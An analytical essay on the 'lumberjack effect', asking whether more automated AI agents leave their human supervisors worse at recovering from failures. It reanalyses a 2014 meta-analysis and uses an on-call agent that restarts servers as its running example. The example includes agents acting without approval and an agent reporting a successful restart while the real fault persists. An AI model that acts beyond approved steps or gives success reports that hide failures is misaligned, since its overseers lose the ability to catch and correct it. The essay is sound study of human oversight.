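# The lumberjack effect: does automation that chooses and acts leave agent supervisors worse at recovering from failure?

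## Degrees of automation and what an agent's supervisor does

The lumberjack effect is the claim that the more of a task a machine takes over, the better person and machine perform together while the machine works as intended, but the worse the person copes when it fails. The claim comes from human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines, and its evidence comes largely from simulations of flying, air traffic control and process control. The name comes from the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls", which the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, used to explain the idea to an audience at NASA. The standing tree represents automation that gets things right, and the fall represents its failure. Wickens bases the claim on a 2014 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of earlier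 experiments. It is still an open question whether the trade-off also holds for people who supervise AI agents.

Wickens counts two kinds of failure: breakdowns, such as a software bug or a dead calculator battery, and automation that acts in ways its user did not expect because the user had a different idea of how it worked. He puts the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in the second group. He also expects people to respond worst to the first failure, which catches them entirely by surprise.

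Designers weigh the benefit of automation that works against the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability. If the lumberjack trade-off is real, they can't treat that harm as fixed, because it grows with the share of the task that the machine does. An agent that fails half as often as its predecessor can still produce more expected harm from failures, if each failure does more than twice as much harm because nobody recovers from it in time.

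This concern predates the term "lumberjack effect". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants whose designers had automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it went wrong. Both jobs need skills and knowledge that people keep up only by running the plant themselves. Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the trouble people have taking over a system they have only been watching. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to AI agents, but their position paper builds on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

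### What supervising an agent involves

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and executing them with tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and stops, an agent can open a file, run a command, read the result and go on to the next action without further human input. Its supervisor is the person who sets the task, watches or reviews the work, and has to notice and repair failures. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

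The supervisor first sets the task by describing the goal in ordinary language and deciding what the agent may access and which steps need permission. The supervisor then reviews the agent's requests for approval. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and on several subscription plans the agent now proceeds by default without a manual approval at each step. The 97% is hard to interpret because most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes, and a careful supervisor would approve those too.

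When supervisors approve fewer steps, watching becomes a larger part of their job. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in a study by Anthropic, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked unusual, and the most trusting users let the agent run for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of work, citing vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display.

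An agent's supervisor often has the opposite problem of too much to follow. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and the settings it passes to them, its exchanges with other software, and its output, all of which arrive faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

So a good deal of supervision happens afterwards, when the supervisor reads the finished code or the agent's own summary, which can hide failures. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. When something goes wrong, the supervisor has to take over, which means stopping the agent, working out what it changed, undoing the damage, and either finishing by hand or writing better instructions. The supervisor is usually a user who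 has to oversee the agent on top of their own work.

### Four stages and a night-time fault

To describe how much of a task a machine has taken over, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model in 2000 that divides the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and implementing the action.

Suppose a shop's ordering site starts to return errors at three in the morning. An agent that works only at the first stage fetches the logs, the files in which the servers record requests and errors, and the engineer on call, woken by an alert, does the rest. If the agent also covers the second stage, it reads the logs and diagnoses the fault, such as a server running out of memory. At the third stage it recommends a fix, such as restarting the server. At the fourth it applies the fix, and the engineer may not find out about the problem until later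 that morning.

Products that do this are on sale. Microsoft illustrates its Azure SRE Agent, which manages services in the company's cloud, with an alert about high memory use at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours and that nobody has released new software recently. It retrieves a past incident that a restart resolved and proposes another restart. The engineer approves it, or in autonomous mode the agent restarts the service without approval, and memory use drops to 42%. This is a vendor's illustration with a good outcome, but a restart clears the memory without removing whatever filled it, so the engineer may still have to find the cause in the morning.

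The level of automation is how much of the work the machine does within each stage. Wickens explains levels with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. When the aid only helps the pilot assess the situation, a low-level aid shows all nearby aircraft, and a high-level aid shows only the most threatening one. When it helps with the decision, a low-level aid offers a choice (climb, or turn left), and a high-level aid gives a command to climb, which the automation sometimes carries out itself. The same levels apply to the failing web service.

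| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The agent fetches all logs from the past hour | The agent shows only the lines it judges relevant |
| Analysing information | The agent lists several possible causes | The agent names one cause |
| Selecting an action | The agent offers several fixes | The agent settles on one fix |
| Implementing the action | The agent runs one command at a time and waits for the engineer in between | The agent runs every command without asking |

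The level of automation at one stage does not determine the level at the next. An agent may diagnose a fault alone and leave the choice of fix entirely to the engineer, or the engineer may diagnose the fault by hand and let the agent choose and apply the fix.

The settings of real products do not correspond exactly to the stages. Microsoft's 2025 preview documentation listed three modes for its agent. In read-only mode the agent inspects and reports, in review mode it changes things only with express approval, and in autonomous mode it acts without waiting. Even in read-only mode, the agent could advise on what to do, so it already crossed the action-selection boundary, the step from automation that analyses a situation to automation that selects what to do about it.

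According to Microsoft, the Approve and Deny buttons in Review mode appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails, posts to Teams channels and queries outside data sources without approval, unless someone has set up further controls. An engineer who believes the agent needs approval for every action is therefore mistaken about the level of automation for some of its actions.

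### Ranking one system above another

Degree of automation combines stages and levels into a single ranking, from less automation to more. Researchers compare two systems by three rules, and each rule assumes that all else is equal:

1. A higher level within the same stage counts as more automation.
2. A later stage at the same level counts as more automation.
3. Higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages therefore also count as more automation.

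Under the first rule, an agent that names one cause for the failing website ranks above one that lists five. Under the second, an agent that chooses a fix ranks above one that stops after choosing a diagnosis. Under the third, an agent that chooses and applies the fix unaided ranks above one that only lists possible causes.

Each system can be described by four numbers, one per stage, where 0 means the engineer does the work by hand, 1 means a low level of automation and 2 means a high level. An agent that picks out the relevant log lines and names the cause is (2, 2, 0, 0). One that also chooses the fix and applies it without asking is (2, 2, 2, 2). Automation of a later stage is usually added to automation of the earlier ones. When it is, one system is more automated than another if none of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher.

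Some pairs of agents can't be ranked by degree of automation. The agent at (2, 2, 0, 0) names a single cause and leaves the fix to the engineer, while an agent at (2, 1, 1, 0) lists several possible causes and offers a few fixes to choose from. The first does more of the analysis, but the second reaches a later stage. Adding up the numbers, which gives four for both, can't rank them either. A sum assumes that going from a low to a high level of analysis is worth as much as going from no help with the choice of action to a little help, and there is no accepted scale on which to check that. Because the numbers give only an order, a researcher can find that recovery gets worse as the degree of automation rises, but not that doubling the automation doubles the harm.

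It is disputed whether even the order is informative outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning report that models of this kind have been of little use for predicting performance in complex process control.

### What gets better and what gets worse

Routine performance is how well person and machine do the task together while the automation works as intended. For the failing website, one could measure it as the minutes until customers can order again. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the task by hand after the automation has broken down completely. Say the agent is offline that night, and an engineer who has not read a raw log in months has to find the fault alone. The lumberjack claim predicts that this engineer will do worse than a similar engineer who has also lost their agent, but whose agent had only ever fetched the logs.

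The usual explanation for the difference is situation awareness, a person's grasp of the task and the machine. Mica Endsley, whose definition the field mostly uses, divides it into three levels: perceiving the current state, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The engineer needs to see that a third of orders are failing, understand that the server is short of memory, and expect the other servers to follow within the hour. The engineer needs the same awareness of the agent, including what it has already changed and what it is about to do.

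Experimenters often measure situation awareness by asking people about the current state of the system. In air traffic control simulations that Wickens describes, a typical question was about the relative altitude of a particular flight. This awareness takes time to build, and an engineer woken by an alert at three in the morning has not had that time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants, by contrast, would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

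Automation can also keep running but give wrong advice or take a wrong action. A person who follows the advice or lets the action stand commits an error of commission. Suppose the website's errors come from a database that has run out of disk space, but the agent finds high memory use and recommends a restart. An engineer who approves the restart makes this error, as does one who reads in the morning that the agent restarted the server on its own and does nothing further. Researchers pair this with the error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm. A test of return-to-manual performance would catch neither kind of error, because the agent never stopped working.

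## The 2014 meta-analysis that found the trade-off

By the early 2010s, experiments comparing more and less automated versions of the same system had produced conflicting results. Some found the trade-off, some did not, and one suggested that people did best with a medium level of automation. Many had so few participants that they could have missed a real effect. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 of these experiments in *Human Factors*.

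The 2014 meta-analysis found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved but performance after a return to manual control got worse. Both effects looked stronger in experiments where automation crossed the boundary into selecting actions. The evidence for the routine benefit is good, but the evidence on recovery comes from only nine experiments, and the result about the boundary seems to come from two.

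### How the experiments became ranks

Onnasch and colleagues searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked other researchers for reports that were hard to find. An experiment qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. The tasks included air traffic control, directing drones, moving a robotic arm and keeping the air in a simulated spacecraft breathable. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

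Six years later, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues described a stricter rule that also required each experiment to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness. The table in the 2014 paper doesn't fit that description, because five of the 18 experiments have no value for either. Those five provide evidence about the benefits of automation but not its costs.

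The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment in two ways. For the degree of automation, manual work got rank 0, the least automated aid rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. Onnasch assigned these ranks, and Wickens and Manzey checked them. The order was always clear because no experiment compared a system that automates a later stage with one that automates an earlier stage at a higher level, as a comparison of the agents at (2, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0) would.

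Ranking the results was harder because few of the papers reported effect sizes, which measure how large the difference between two conditions was and which a meta-analysis normally collects from each experiment. Onnasch and colleagues used statistical significance instead. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. The better of two conditions got the higher rank if they differed significantly, and otherwise they shared a rank.

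When an experiment measured the same thing in several ways, the researchers merged the rankings into one. They then calculated how closely the automation ranks matched the result ranks in each experiment and averaged those figures across experiments.

### Working out one correlation

The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The calculation is short enough to do by hand.

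Suppose engineers can use any of three agents to fix the failing website. They get the site working fastest with the agent that chooses the fix, and their times with the other two don't differ significantly.

| Agent | Automation rank | Performance rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the logs | 1 | 1.5 |
| Also names the cause | 2 | 1.5 |
| Also chooses the fix | 3 | 3 |

The two agents that tie would have had ranks 1 and 2, so each gets the average, 1.5. Three agents make three pairs:

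- Fetching against naming the cause: a tie in performance, so this pair counts neither way.
- Fetching against choosing the fix: the more automated agent did better, so the rankings agree.
- Naming the cause against choosing the fix: the more automated agent did better again, so the rankings agree.

That makes two pairs that agree and none that disagree. The usual formula with a correction for ties is:

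tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on performance)

All three pairs differ in automation and two of them differ in performance, so tau = (2 − 0) ÷ √(3 × 2) = 2 ÷ 2.449 = 0.816. If engineers had performed worse with the agent that chooses the fix than with the other two, tau would have been −0.816. The 2014 table includes this value four times, twice as +0.816 on measures of routine performance and twice as −0.816.

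Tau doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose engineers who lose the most automated agent need 20 seconds longer to repair an online shop's site than engineers who lose a simpler agent. A 20-second delay would hardly affect the shop, but tau would be the same if the delay were two hours, as long as both differences were significant. An average tau of −.34 therefore doesn't show how much slower or less accurate people become.

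The method's results also depend on how many people took part. A small experiment often fails to reach significance even when there is a real difference, so its conditions are scored as tied. In a very large experiment, even a trivial difference can produce a tau of 1. Most meta-analyses address this by giving more precise experiments more weight, but this one counted every experiment equally.

Tau also depends on the number of conditions. With two conditions, it can only be −1, 0 or +1, so a single significant difference produces the most extreme value possible. With four, five significant differences in the same direction and one tie produce only .913. Jamieson and Skraaning, who used the same ranking method on their own experiment, write that they have "lingering questions" about whether the method supports conclusions about the degree of automation.

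### What the averages showed

Onnasch and colleagues tested each average against zero, with these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p value, one-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +.29 | .042 |
| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | none |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
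| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The result for routine performance is the most secure. Tau was positive in 12 of the 16 experiments, zero in three, and negative in one. Even a two-sided test would give a p value of about .001.

The nine taus for return-to-manual performance in the published table are .025, −.837, 0, −.408, −.333, .333, −.816, 0 and −1. Onnasch and colleagues count five negative results and three that show no relationship, treating .025 as zero. They don't discuss the one positive result, .333.

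The values in the table can be used to check the published averages. Onnasch and colleagues did not publish the further calculations below, which use the same table. The nine taus average −.337, with a standard deviation of .465. Dividing .465 by the square root of nine gives a standard error of .155, and dividing the average by the standard error gives t = −2.18, which matches the published figure.

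The t value of −2.18 is significant at the 5% level on the one-tailed test that Onnasch and colleagues used, but not on a two-tailed test. A one-tailed test looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and with nine experiments it requires t to be below −1.86. A two-tailed test allows for an effect in either direction and requires t to be below −2.31 or above 2.31.

The one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that recovery would get worse, but an effect in the other direction was also plausible. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite an earlier experiment in which people recovered better after using the most automated aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. They add that differences in time pressure and practice made that result hard to interpret.

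The average also depends heavily on individual experiments. Leaving out any one of the three with the most negative taus brings t to about −1.71, which is not significant even in a one-tailed test, where the threshold for the remaining eight experiments is −1.89.

A t-test treats the nine taus as independent, but they come from only three research groups. Mica Endsley co-wrote four of the experiments, Raja Parasuraman co-wrote three, and Manzey and Onnasch's laboratory in Berlin ran the other two. The average tau is about −.3 for Endsley's experiments, zero for Parasuraman's and −.9 for Berlin's. The averages may differ because the groups used different tasks and aids, but there are too few experiments to tell.

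Onnasch and colleagues also compared the two kinds of performance within each experiment. They report that tau was higher for routine than for return-to-manual performance in eight of nine experiments that measured both, but the table has both values for only eight experiments, and the pattern holds in seven of them. This is weaker support for a trade-off than it sounds, because tau can be higher for routine performance even when more automation doesn't make return-to-manual performance worse. In one of the seven experiments, for example, tau was +.6 for routine performance and 0 for return-to-manual performance.

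The workload result is weaker than its published p value of .056 suggests. The 12 taus give t = −1.284, for which the p value should be about .11. The result also misses the table's threshold of −1.363, which is for a one-tailed test at the 10% level. Results varied widely across the individual experiments. More automation was associated with lower workload in six, higher workload in two, and neither in four.

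Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined studies of partly automated driving and found no significant difference in mental workload. Partly automated driving is only one point on the scale from less to more automation, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, but it is a reason not to assume that people feel less busy when they hand over work.

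The negative trend for situation awareness falls just short of significance, with a t value of −1.809 against a one-tailed 5% threshold of −1.812. Onnasch and colleagues call the trend weaker than expected and advise caution because of the low statistical power. The most negative value possible, −1, came from a then-unpublished experiment by Li and others, apparently the study of automation in simulated robotic arm control that Li, Wickens and colleagues later published. Without that value, the average shrinks to −.22 and t to −1.38.

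### What counted as a failure

In the 2014 results, "failure" has a narrower meaning than usual. Return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task themselves when the automation is unavailable, so it covers an agent being offline but not an agent restarting the wrong server.

Onnasch and colleagues counted mistakes of that second sort as evidence about situation awareness, reasoning that a person who follows wrong advice has not noticed the automation's mistake. They combined direct and indirect measures of awareness. For the direct measures, experimenters questioned people about the state of the system or asked them to rate their own awareness of it. The indirect measures were errors, including errors of omission, errors of commission and mistakes about which mode the automation was in.

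That inference is reasonable, but it makes the outcome hard to separate from its explanation. According to the lumberjack account, people handle failures badly because they lose awareness. If following a wrong recommendation counts as lost awareness, part of the evidence for the explanation consists of the same failures it is meant to explain.

A person can also commit the error after checking the relevant information. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to catch it. These 11 seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in, and they could have truthfully told an experimenter that they had checked the diagnosis.

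The meta-analysis omits some evidence about wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one with pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft and one with a simulated military command task, in which wrong advice harmed decisions more when the aid was more automated. Both experiments are among the 18, but the table has no situation-awareness value for either, even though Onnasch and colleagues said they would count following wrong advice as an error. Including those results would probably have strengthened the case against high degrees of automation.

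In their later summary, Wickens and colleagues say that higher degrees of automation worsened "failure performance". They define failure more broadly there, as automation either becoming unavailable or making errors. The average of −.34 supports their claim for automation that has stopped. For automation that keeps running but makes errors, the meta-analysis has only the borderline average of −.29, which also includes people's answers to questions about the system.

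A supervisor can easily see that someone else has to repair the site when the agent is plainly offline, but gets no such signal when the agent reports a successful restart while the database is still full.

### The jump at the action-selection boundary

Onnasch and colleagues looked for factors that might explain why the trade-off was strong in some experiments and absent in others. They considered practice time, participants' expertise, the number of tasks people did at once and the design of the displays. None made a clear difference, though with so few experiments they were reluctant to conclude that displays have no effect. They also wanted to know whether experiencing a failure during training helped, but none of the experiments had tested this.

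The factor that stood out was whether automation only gathers or analyses information or also selects an action. For the six experiments that compared the two, Onnasch and colleagues report an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 for all the experiments. They concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once the machine takes over some or all of the choice of action, and suggested that choosing actions themselves helps people maintain situation awareness.

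A value of −.90 is close to the strongest possible result, and the six experiments make it sound well supported. The published table suggests otherwise:

| Measure | All experiments | Published average for the six | Recalculated average for the six | How many of the six have a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +.51 | +.68 | +.74 | 6 |
| Return-to-manual performance | −.34 | −.90 | −.91 | 2 |
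| Situation awareness | −.29 | none | −.24 | 3 |

Only two of the six experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance. The 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues has −.816, and a 2011 experiment from the same laboratory has −1. Their average is −.908, so the published −.90 almost certainly comes from these two. Jamieson and Skraaning reprint the table's rows for two of the other four experiments, and those rows also have no return-to-manual value.

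In the recalculation, the six values for routine performance average +.74, but Onnasch and colleagues report +.68, and nothing in the paper explains the difference. They may have used slightly different data for this part of the analysis. The nine return-to-manual values do reproduce the overall average and t value, so the table is unlikely to omit another experiment.

Much of the general result also comes from the two Berlin experiments, in which students looked after the same simulated life-support system. Without them, the average tau for return-to-manual performance across the remaining seven experiments is −.17 (t = −1.21, one-tailed p ≈ .14). The overall finding that recovery gets worse and the finding about the boundary are therefore not independent evidence.

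It's also doubtful that these experiments show harm from handing over the choice of action. Manzey and colleagues gave each student one of three aids. The first only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. When the students had to work by hand again, only those with the third aid failed to improve on their initial performance. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this "weak". The difference appeared in how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range, but not in how fast or how accurately students diagnosed faults.

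To test the effect, they pooled the students who had used the diagnosing and recommending aids and compared them with the rest. This gives three conditions with one tie, and so a tau of −.816. The tie is between the diagnosing and recommending aids, which sit on either side of the action-selection boundary. Crossing that boundary is supposed to do the damage, but this experiment showed no sign that it did. The damage appeared one step later, when the machine also took over the execution.

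The 2011 experiment compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also carried out the repair. It had no aid that stopped at a recommendation, so it can't separate the effect of choosing a repair from the effect of carrying it out. With only two aids, any significant difference would give a tau of −1 or +1. The students had difficulty returning to manual work mainly in a night session, after they had been awake for more than 20 hours.

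For the engineer with the failing website, it matters whether people get worse at recovering from failures once an agent chooses the fix, or only once it also carries the fix out. In the first case, an agent that recommends a restart is already a risk, even if the engineer types the command. In the second, the engineer could take the recommendation and stay in practice by carrying it out. Clicking Approve and letting the agent do the rest would not help, since the students who did worst in the 2012 experiment had also confirmed each plan before the aid acted.

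The situation-awareness values don't support a jump at the boundary. Three of the six experiments have a situation-awareness value, and these are 0, −.707 and 0. Their average, −.24, is slightly less negative than the average for all the experiments, although loss of awareness is supposed to be why recovery suffers.

Even the −.707 seems to show only that students with an aid were more likely to misdiagnose a fault than students without one, not that the error became more likely as the aid became more automated. Manzey and colleagues gave every group with an aid one wrong diagnosis. It misled 42.9% of the students whose aid only diagnosed faults, 50% of those whose aid also recommended actions and 35.7% of those whose aid also carried them out, with no significant difference between the groups. Among students without an aid, only one in 14 got the same fault wrong. If the manual group ranks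 first and the three aided groups tie behind it, three of the six pairs disagree with the automation ranking and the other three are ties, so tau is −3 ÷ √(6 × 3) = −.707.

Onnasch and colleagues looked at several possible explanations after the results were in, and the more explanations a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one will fit by chance. They describe the analysis as post hoc, yet they also call it the most promising account of their findings. The boundary had a theory behind it before they looked, which makes it a better candidate than a factor picked at random. It still needs an experiment that compares a diagnosing aid, a recommending aid and an executing aid and then takes all three away, with far more people than the 14 or 16 in each of the Berlin groups.

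### The authors' limits and their advice

Onnasch and colleagues write that their results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack hypothesis, but they also name several weaknesses. They had few experiments, and ranks could not show how large the effects were or whether harm rises steadily with automation. Sorting differences into significant and non-significant also discarded information, which they think may have led them to underestimate the trends in individual experiments. That is possible where a real difference missed significance, but the sorting can also exaggerate a trend, because it turns a small difference that just reaches significance into a full step in rank.

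Wickens and colleagues later pointed out an "obvious drawback", the lack of experiments with real operators in complex workplaces. They now considered it an open question whether the effect applies there.

In their 2014 paper, Onnasch and colleagues found no clear optimum level of automation. Their advice to designers was partly a reply to the view that medium levels are best. In their view, each increase in the degree of automation, even from a low level, seems to raise the risk of poor recovery.

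A rank correlation doesn't show whether performance falls at each step, though. In the 2012 experiment, return-to-manual performance was about the same after using the diagnosing and the recommending aid, and dropped only after using the executing one. That single drop produced a tau of −.816, which looks like a strong downward trend. Onnasch and colleagues explain that the difference matters because, if return-to-manual performance holds steady up to a certain degree of automation, designers should automate up to that point. They would gain routine performance and lose nothing when the machine fails.

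They recommend that, in systems where recovery is a serious concern, people stay involved, at least to some extent, in both choosing and carrying out actions. They expect this to keep the risk fairly low but not remove it. The two Berlin experiments support the advice about carrying out actions more strongly than the advice about choosing them.

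## Why handing over the choice of action should hurt recovery

Two small experiments can't establish that recovery gets worse once a machine selects the action, so the claim also depends on a good reason to expect it, which Onnasch and colleagues had. An engineer who chooses the fix for a failing website has to look at the logs, rule out other causes and think about what the fix will do. If an agent supplies the fix, the engineer can skip that work, which does no harm as long as the agent is right.

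### From one choice to a slow repair

Suppose the shop's agent has restarted the server on most nights for a month, and the errors stopped each time. The engineer no longer has to decide anything, so they turn to other work. They stop opening the logs and disk-use graphs and read only the agent's one-line summary. After a few weeks, they still think memory is the site's weak point, although the database has been filling its disk the whole time. When the disk is full and the errors return, the engineer either spends an hour finding out what has changed or approves another restart.

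Any of these steps can fail. For example, an engineer who spent the free time studying the site's graphs would know more about the site than before the agent was deployed.

Slides from SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's company, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding what state it is in. An alert solves only the first problem. The simulated life-support system in the two Berlin experiments also had a fault alarm, so if students did badly after losing their aid, it was because they had trouble diagnosing or controlling the system, not because they missed the fault.

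A recommended action is also harder to check than a diagnosis. The engineer can look up whether the database has run out of disk space. But whether to restart the server right away depends on how the shop weighs the orders a restart would interrupt against those it loses while the errors continue. An agent can therefore find the right cause and still choose a fix the engineer would have rejected, and the engineer can't detect this from a graph.

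### Three explanations with different predictions

Onnasch and colleagues based their explanation on memory research. In 1978, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed that people remember words better when they produce them from a cue than when they simply read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Likewise, an engineer who works out that the server needs a restart should remember the reasons for ruling out other causes better than one who reads every word of the same reasoning in the agent's summary.

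A different explanation is that people use the time they save to do other work, and this competing work harms recovery. If so, it makes no difference who chose the fix, and an engineer with nothing else to do should recover well.

Another explanation is complacency, the researchers' term for checking automation too little. Each successful restart makes the next failure seem less likely, so complacency should grow during a run of successes and shrink after a visible failure. It should also depend more on the agent's record than on the stage it automates, since people will check an agent that has always named the right cause as little as one that has always applied the right fix.

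| Explanation | If the engineer reads all the logs but the agent chooses | If the engineer has no other work | If the agent has recently failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation effect | Recovery still suffers | Recovery still suffers | Recovery still suffers |
| Attention to other work | Recovery is fine | Recovery is fine | Little change while the other work remains |
| Learned complacency | Recovery is fine | Recovery still suffers | Recovery improves |

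The explanations can all be true at once. For example, a complacent engineer, who expects no failures, will turn to other work more readily. But each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the cause is the generation effect, engineers should write down their own fix before they see the agent's. If it is competing work, they need fewer other duties while on call. If it is complacency, they need to see the agent fail during training.

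### When the automation stops

In an early test in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task to different degrees with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. They then had the system fail. People who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions themselves. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as people who had worked manually, but they understood the situation less well.

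That pattern fits the generation effect better than the other explanations. Someone who had been looking elsewhere should have missed the facts themselves. Navigation was also the participants' only task, so no other work could draw their attention away. In the 2014 table, the experiment has the same tau, −.837, for situation awareness and return-to-manual performance. One would expect this if poor awareness slows recovery, but also if passive watching harms both separately.

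A later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber is harder to reconcile with the chain. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes 30 people doing a dynamic control task at different levels of automation. They were more aware of the situation when the machine chose the action, but they recovered worse from a failure when the machine had also been carrying out the actions for them. In the 2014 table, this experiment has a tau of +.597 for awareness and almost zero for return-to-manual performance, so more automation went with better awareness but not with better recovery.

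Control was again the only task, and participants who no longer had to choose may have used the time to watch the system. That would fit the attention explanation, but it doesn't explain why people who understood more in this experiment didn't recover better.

The 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues also suggests that the harm comes from handing over execution, since only the students whose aid carried out the repairs had trouble returning to manual work. If the generation effect explains this result, generating the sequence of actions matters more than generating the decision behind it.

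The 2011 experiment from the same Berlin laboratory tested for complacency. Half of its 32 students had the diagnosing aid and half had the executing one. Each student attended one session by day and one at night after going without sleep. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the students worked by hand in the first and last. Verifying a diagnosis required certain readings, and the screen hid each reading until a student clicked on it, so the researchers could count how many of the required readings each student opened.

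The tired students checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully, yet they were at greater risk of doing badly when they returned to manual work. If too little checking were the main cause of poor recovery, they should have done better. But sleep loss could have harmed their manual work directly, so the result weakens the complacency explanation without ruling it out.

The students also kept their ability to diagnose faults. Across both groups and both sessions, they identified 91.9% of faults correctly in the first manual block and 96.1% in the last. They were still learning the system, as most laboratory participants are, so an experiment that lasts a few days is a poor test of whether people lose skills after months of relying on automation. That loss may be a larger risk for an engineer who hasn't read a raw log in months.

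### When the automation is wrong

Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice during simulated flights. One display told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane and left the response to them. Another display also told them what to do. Both groups made more correct decisions than pilots with no aid when the display was right, and did worse than them when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when the display also gave commands.

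The pilots often followed the wrong advice even though it did not fit the aircraft movement they could feel. Attention to other work does not easily explain this, because a pilot can feel the aircraft move without looking at an instrument. It seems more likely that they noticed the conflict but trusted the display, or felt the movement without registering what it meant.

In a simulated military command task, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared an aid that organised information with three levels of aid that helped with the decision. People made less accurate decisions when the advice was wrong, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a single best decision. People who get one recommendation may think less about the alternatives, as the generation effect would suggest. A simpler explanation is that an aid offering several options can be wrong about the best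 one and still list the right one, so the person can still pick it without being any more aware of the situation.

In both experiments the automation kept running, so neither shows how well people would have worked if the aid had gone blank.

The best evidence that people learn complacency comes from two earlier studies with the life-support simulation, which Manzey and colleagues also summarise. In one study 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and in the other 75% did. Most of them had not fully checked the diagnosis, and people were more likely to skip checks if they had never seen the aid fail, for example during training. Only a minority of the people who checked everything still followed the wrong diagnosis.

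The 2012 experiment complicates this, because most of the students misled by the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can make the same error in different ways. Some don't check enough, some see contradictory readings and dismiss them, and some look at the readings without taking them in. An interface that forces engineers to open every log before approving a restart would help only those who don't check enough.

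In that second experiment, a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than a period of reliable work. If this holds for agents, seeing one bad restart may increase an engineer's caution more than a month of good restarts had reduced it. Complacency would then be worst with agents that almost never fail visibly.

Complacency also doesn't explain why a higher degree of automation should hurt recovery more. It could make people worse at handling failures with any aid, but students in the first 2012 experiment were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis when their aid did more.

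In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), participants had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths. With an aid, they were more accurate than people working by hand when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The study uses a computational model to distinguish between a person weighing the advice along with other evidence and the advice triggering the response more or less directly. Better evidence on the screen could change the decision of an engineer who weighs the advice, but if the advice triggers the response, the engineer may approve the restart before the evidence has had any effect.

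### Later experiments that disagree

*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, provides some of the clearest support for the lumberjack effect. Its 36 participants steered a simulated robotic arm between targets. One form of automation recommended which camera to use, and another controlled the arm's path. In some runs the path control failed, and in others a system for avoiding hazards did. As automation moved to later stages, performance improved and workload fell while everything worked, but a failure had severe consequences.

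Path control kept the arm moving, so a failure could send it off course without any warning that the automation had stopped. Participants had to notice the failure before they could correct it. The results therefore combine slow detection with poor recovery, and they can't show how much worse people would have done if an alarm had alerted them immediately. The paper recommends a medium stage of automation.

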